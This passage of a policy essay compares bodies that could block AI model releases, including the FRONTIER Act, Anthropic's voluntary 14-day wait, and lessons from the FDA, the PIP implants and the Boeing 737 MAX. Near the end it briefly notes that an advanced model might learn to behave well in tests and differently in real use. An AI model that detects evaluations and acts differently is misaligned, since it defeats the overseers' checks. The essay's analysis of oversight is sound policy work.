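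Even examiners with legal powers may not use them in time. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. The collapse supports the paper's argument that a power to stop a release must be tested before anyone relies on it. It is also a reason not to expect much from embedded evaluators who have no such power.

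### Fourteen days now, ninety in law

Anthropic has started to apply a weaker version of Amodei's rules to itself. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without people.

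The wait matters more as building gets faster. If a laboratory needs $b$ days to build a successor with its newest model's help and must wait $w$ days before starting, it can produce at most $365/(b+w)$ model generations a year.

| Days to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

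If building a new model took six months, Anthropic's wait would hardly slow the company, which may be why it can adopt the rule alone. If building took five days, the voluntary wait would still permit 19 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would permit fewer than four. Progress wouldn't stop, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Anthropic can also drop its rule at any time.

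Anthropic has separately delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei says that no security or safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if he is disappointed with progress on safety or security by January (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). Dozens of engineers have moved to safety, security and related work. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time.

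Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Objections to an outside veto

Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, similarly complains that rules for frontier laboratories suit companies that can afford many lawyers. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers partly address this, since its heaviest duties fall on the biggest developers. But a start-up trying to catch up with them would still take on those duties as it grew.

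The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. Anthropic's October draft fits this argument poorly because the public learned of it only through a leak, although the company agreed to change it within days of the leak.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would have the power to block a release. The events of June make this a serious worry. The FRONTIER Act addresses it by requiring written reasons, expiry dates and a hearing where the secretary has to make the case. The judge in Anthropic's proposal would give developers more protection from a vindictive official, but would slow the response to a real emergency.

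Expertise may be harder to provide than a fair procedure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the Act for doing little to set up the office that would implement it. If the Commerce Department lacked people who could recognise an imminent catastrophe, the secretary would seldom use the power, or would rely on a competitor's claims when using it. Licensed evaluators could supply some of this expertise, but thezvi doubts that audits will have "teeth" and thinks a determined company could game a required risk report. The Act also omits whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, so an employee who reported a danger to the government could lose their job.

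Sacks says China will win if America makes its developers wait for approval. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if developers did no useful work during them, but they could do a lot, so the actual loss would be smaller. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres and guarding models against theft. It is uncertain whether these measures would be enough.

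Congress is unlikely to settle any of this soon. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both houses. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again if it hasn't passed by then.

### The six-part count

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would add a veto point but no government approval stage. This count is based on that version of the bill, and the information on penalties comes from PolicyRisk.

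| Part of the six-part count | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Approvals to start | None from the government |
| Approvals to widen or release | None from the government for an individual model; licensed evaluators assess very large developers' safety frameworks |
| Who can stop it | Formal: Secretary of Commerce; a federal court can enforce the order, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. De facto: possibly a licensed evaluator, by alerting the secretary |
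| Deadline and silence rule | Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final ones after 90 unless renewed; if the secretary does nothing, the release goes ahead |
| Appeal | Expedited hearing, with the burden on the secretary; then the federal district court in Washington, with a further appeal |
| Outcome | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee; not law |

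## How regulators differ from the other bodies that approve a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block a model as dangerous, while a licensed evaluator who found the same danger could only warn the Secretary. The bodies that decide on releases also differ in who pays them and in what they lose when they are wrong. There are decades of evidence from medicine and aviation on how much those differences matter.

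### Seven kinds of body

The table describes typical arrangements, and every row has exceptions. A "bad release" is an unsafe product that the body let through, and a "bad refusal" is a safe one that it stopped or delayed.

| Body | Source of power | Who pays | Deadline | Duty to give reasons | Appeal | What it loses by each error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Statute | Taxpayers, often with applicants' fees | Usually a target | Usually | Often a tribunal or court | Bad release: public trust. Bad refusal: little, unless people complain loudly |
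| Minister and staff | Office, influence, laws written for other purposes | Taxpayers | Rarely any | Little when the request is informal | Courts, if there is a formal order | Bad release: blame, if the public makes the connection. Bad refusal: support from industry |
| Company board or safety committee | Company law and the company's rules | The company | Set by the company, if at all | Only where law or the rules require it | None outside the company | Bad release: lawsuits and reputation. Bad refusal: sales and a lead over competitors |
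| Business partner | Contract, or control of something the developer needs | The partner | Set by contract, if at all | Rarely | A contract claim, or another partner | Bad release: shared blame. Bad refusal: sales, or nothing if it sells a rival product |
| Ethics committee | Law, or the rules of a hospital or funder | Public bodies or institutions, sometimes applicants | Often a target | Usually | Resubmission or another committee | Bad release: harm to participants, blame for the institution. Bad refusal: almost nothing |
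| Private certifier | Designation by a government | The applicant | Set by contract | Usually for a refusal | Its own appeal process, or another certifier | Bad release: liability and its designation, perhaps years later. Bad refusal: a client, quickly |
| Evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Access that the developer agrees to give | Taxpayers for the Institute; donors or developers for others | The developer's launch date | None, though it may publish | None, since it makes no binding decision | Bad release: credibility. False alarm: credibility and perhaps future access |

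An ethics committee and a private certifier can both refuse a project, but they have opposite incentives, because the committee risks almost nothing by turning down a good study, while the certifier may lose a client by turning down a good product. A company's board has reason to avoid both delaying a safe release, which loses sales, and approving a dangerous one, which brings lawsuits. But the company would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophic release, because most victims would be strangers who might never recover their losses from it.

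Ministers and their staff usually follow the least procedure. The Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval for AI, yet argues that the White House's handling of Fable 5 was in some ways worse, because a formal process would have included public reasons and a chance to appeal. In the same article, Cato complains that the FDA could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. A formal process therefore doesn't prevent abuse, but it does give a developer written reasons to challenge, which a telephone call doesn't.

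### Why a drug regulator waits

In the early 1960s, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. According to the magazine Asterisk, the Washington Post reported her refusal in July 1962, while a drug reform bill was struggling in Congress. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and the bill became law that autumn. Her refusal, the FDA's most famous success, helped the agency gain power.

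Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, builds a mathematical model of a regulator that wants to protect a reputation like this. The regulator watches harm accumulate in a drug's trials according to

$$X(t) = \mu t + \sigma z(t).$$

Here $X(t)$ is the harm observed by time $t$, $\mu$ is the drug's true danger, $\sigma$ is how noisy the trials are, and $z(t)$ is a random term with mean zero and variance $t$. From the data alone, the estimate of the danger is $X(t)/t$, with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$. Waiting four times as long halves the standard error, so the regulator learns less from each extra month than from the one before.

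The regulator treats approval as a decision it can't reverse, or can't reverse without damaging its reputation. It therefore waits to approve a drug until the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by more than the value of what it could learn by waiting.

This caution can go too far because the public sees a harmful approval much more easily than a harmful delay or rejection. Someone who dies while a drug is under review may never have heard of the drug. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says a harmful approval can be "a career killer", while keeping a useful drug from patients is "usually a nonevent".

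The asymmetry weakens when the people waiting are organised. In October 1988, AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments. In Carpenter's model, which includes this kind of pressure, the first drug for a disease tends to be approved faster than later ones, even if a later one is better. Companies that apply often also tend to get faster approvals, even if their safety record is below average, because the regulator knows more about them.

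Earlier researchers had found that large drug companies got faster decisions, and many took this as a sign that industry had captured the regulator. Carpenter shows that a regulator with no favourites could produce the same pattern. If an AI regulator cleared OpenAI's tenth model faster than a start-up's first, that alone wouldn't be evidence of capture, though the start-up would still be at a disadvantage.

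An AI regulator may be less cautious than the FDA. Customers and investors notice a delayed model at once, and officials constantly hear that delays help China. Harm from a bad approval might also be harder to trace, since investigators may never learn which model helped a hacker. Both differences would push the regulator to approve models sooner.

The FDA's veto also stops drugs that it never formally refuses, because companies drop them first. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the news rarely reports this when it happens in phase II. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that even a profitable drug company behaves well toward the regulator because its future profits depend on approvals it doesn't have yet. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which rich technology companies can budget for as a yearly expense. A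 frontier developer that releases several models a year would need the regulator's goodwill even more often than a drug company.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency has accepted target dates in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines. Missing one doesn't approve the drug automatically, so the deadlines are weaker than the EU's 30-day rule for real-world tests.

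Carpenter, the physician Jerry Avorn and the medical student Evan Zucker used approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to study whether even these targets changed decisions, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). In their first results, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

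The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. An FDA spokesperson said the agency hadn't yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

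Those percentages are about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time, but with so few drugs, a handful of corrections can change the ratio a lot. The correction had already reduced it from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

Difficult drugs might also take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often, whether or not anyone rushes. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. They found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. The drugs approved in those surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Regulators may still choose which applications to finish before Christmas, but together the two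 studies make it likely that pressure to finish lowers the quality of some decisions.

Deadlines can still be worthwhile. The average time to approve a drug fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, which gave patients useful drugs more than a year earlier. The evidence counts more strongly against treating silence as approval than against deadlines themselves. If officials hurry to meet a target even when missing it has no legal consequence, a reviewer who knows that the product will go ahead on day 31 without a decision is under much more pressure.

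### Twelve committees and one protocol

In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same protocol to 12 of Britain's ethics committees, with help from the authority that oversees them. The members didn't know that other committees had it. The trial would compare stopping milk feeds for premature babies during blood transfusions with continuing them, both common practices. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out.

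Nine committees approved the protocol. The three that rejected it all objected to the opt-out consent. Several others had raised the same concern but accepted the researchers' written replies, which were standardised so that every committee had the same information.

Two committees picked at random from the 12 would have disagreed 41% of the time. If a rule had required three randomly picked committees to all approve, the protocol would have passed 38% of the time. The result may not be typical, since the researchers deliberately included contentious features and only 27 of the 88 committees invited had volunteered. Still, these committees read the same file and split because they disagreed about what counts as consent. This complicates the first section's extreme case, in which a shared report leads every reviewer to the same verdict.

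The disagreement also occurs outside Britain. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* found that centres in the same country reached different decisions about a sepsis study run in three countries. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, however, describes 14 American hospital and university boards that treated one low-key improvement study similarly. Approval took 14 days on average, but the sites took 45 days to submit their applications, so the boards weren't the main cause of delay.

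An obvious remedy is to have a single ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, decide for every site. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* explains that since January 2018 the US National Institutes of Health has required this for most of the multi-site studies it funds, to avoid duplicate reviews. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* describes a 2010 editorial in which Jerry Menikoff also gave an ethical reason, warning that when many boards review the same study, responsibility spreads so thinly that participants may be less safe.

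A single review rules out contradictory decisions, but it isn't necessarily quicker. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* followed a brain injury study through ethics review across Europe. Centres that needed only a local committee waited a median of 50 days, while those under a central committee waited 138. The median was 98 days where the central approval covered the whole country without further checks, and 189 where extensive local reviews followed it. The countries differed in other ways too, so centralising may not have caused the delay, but adding a central review without removing the local ones looks like the worst arrangement. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* cites a large US study with a median of 216 days from the first planning call to central approval.

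A single reviewer also makes the outcome all or nothing. If the British trial had needed separate approval at 12 hospitals, it would have gone ahead at nine. If one of those committees had decided for all 12, the trial would have had a 75% chance of running at every hospital and a 25% chance of running at none. The expected number of hospitals is nine either way, but a mistaken approval by a single committee would affect every patient. An AI Office sandbox for the whole EU would involve the same tradeoff.

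### The implants and the inspector

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. Notified bodies are private certifiers, and the AI Act also uses them for some high-risk systems. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland to check its design file and quality system, but TÜV Rheinland didn't have to test the implants.

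PIP secretly filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. After surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

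TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read a company's business records, although it must act if it has evidence that a product may be faulty. In 2021 a Paris appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years.

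The inspection method probably mattered more here than the fee. An inspector on a government salary who announced every visit and never checked the purchase records could also have missed the silicone. But a certifier competing for clients has little reason to adopt more intrusive methods on its own initiative. The same competition is the concern about evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

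The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays and manages them, while the FAA supervises their work and issues the final certificate. This gives the FAA access to engineers who know the aircraft better than its own staff do.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which could push the aircraft's nose down and relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA staff who decided what pilots must learn didn't know this. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived them. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes.

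Delegating the checks saved the FAA work but left it dependent on Boeing to tell it which changes deserved attention. The FAA kept its formal veto until it issued the certificate, but it lacked the information that would have given it a reason to refuse.

Other regulators then used their own vetoes. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. Separate regulators added little protection before the crashes, when most relied on the FAA's certificate, and more afterwards, when they judged for themselves.

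### Evaluators without a veto

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and can't block their release. It is publicly funded, so it doesn't need to please a client as a certifier does. But it depends on developers for access, so a developer can in a sense veto its evaluation.

An evaluator without a veto can still affect a release if someone with more power acts on its warning. The Commerce Department reportedly acted on a warning from Amazon, which also had no formal power over Fable 5. If the evaluator is allowed to publish its warning, the developer will also find it harder to claim later that it didn't know about the problem.

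A reasonable argument for leaving evaluators without a veto is that developers may show more to someone who can't stop them. Suppose an evaluator with full access would find 70% of dangerous faults, and the developer holds back the model after half of the evaluator's warnings. The evaluator then prevents 35% of the dangerous releases. Now suppose a veto makes the developer so guarded that the evaluator finds only 40% of the faults, but can stop every one of those releases. At these invented rates, the veto is slightly better, preventing 40% of dangerous releases instead of 35%. It would be slightly worse if the developer would have heeded 60% of the warnings, because the evaluator would then have prevented 42% without a veto.

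Carpenter and Ezell give a reason to doubt the trade-off. In drug regulation, the regulator gets its information through the veto, because a company can't win approval without supplying the test results the regulator demands. On their account, mandatory testing and the power to refuse strengthen each other. After approval, even the FDA has trouble getting results. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

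A veto is therefore more likely to improve an evaluator's information if the law also requires the developer to hand over its tests. Otherwise, the developer's suspicion could undo much of the benefit.

### Models, medicines and aircraft

The PIP case showed that whoever checks a product needs to examine the version people will use, at a time the maker didn't choose. The same applies to AI, where a developer can alter a model's safeguards after an evaluation more easily than PIP could change its silicone, and without any bad intent. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that training might teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in real use. Unannounced inspections don't help if the model can detect that it is being tested.

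MCAS is a useful precedent for model updates because a late change made a familiar system more dangerous, and the people responsible for one of the decisions didn't hear about it. Utah's prescription agreement could allow the same failure because it doesn't restart the physicians' review after an update.

The methods of drug review transfer less well to AI. A drug is a fixed molecule, so a regulator can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. Users can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new tools, and then it's unclear whether evidence about the original still applies. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to bank stress tests from before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Ziosi and colleagues find that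 methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models remain immature, and that most existing AI risk standards address narrower systems. A private certifier of frontier models would therefore lack many of the standards it needs.

Speed is another obstacle, because a developer may have newer models ready before a ten-month review of the first ends. But AI tests can run in days rather than years, so a regulator with enough staff and computing power could finish a review much sooner. Carpenter and Ezell don't regard any of these problems as permanent. They note, for example, that the largest training runs use so much computing power that the companies supplying it could detect them.

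The comparison fails most seriously on recall. Regulators grounded the MAX within days, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Even an unreleased model is less safe than an abandoned drug on a laboratory shelf, because a thief could copy it. Carpenter's regulator treats approval as irreversible mainly because reversing it is embarrassing. Releasing open weights actually is irreversible, so the case for waiting to learn more is stronger than it is for drugs.

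A national veto also protects people less when they can download the product from another country. Suppose five countries independently review an unsafe open-weight model, and each has a 30% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one approves it is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%, and once one does, people in all five can download it.
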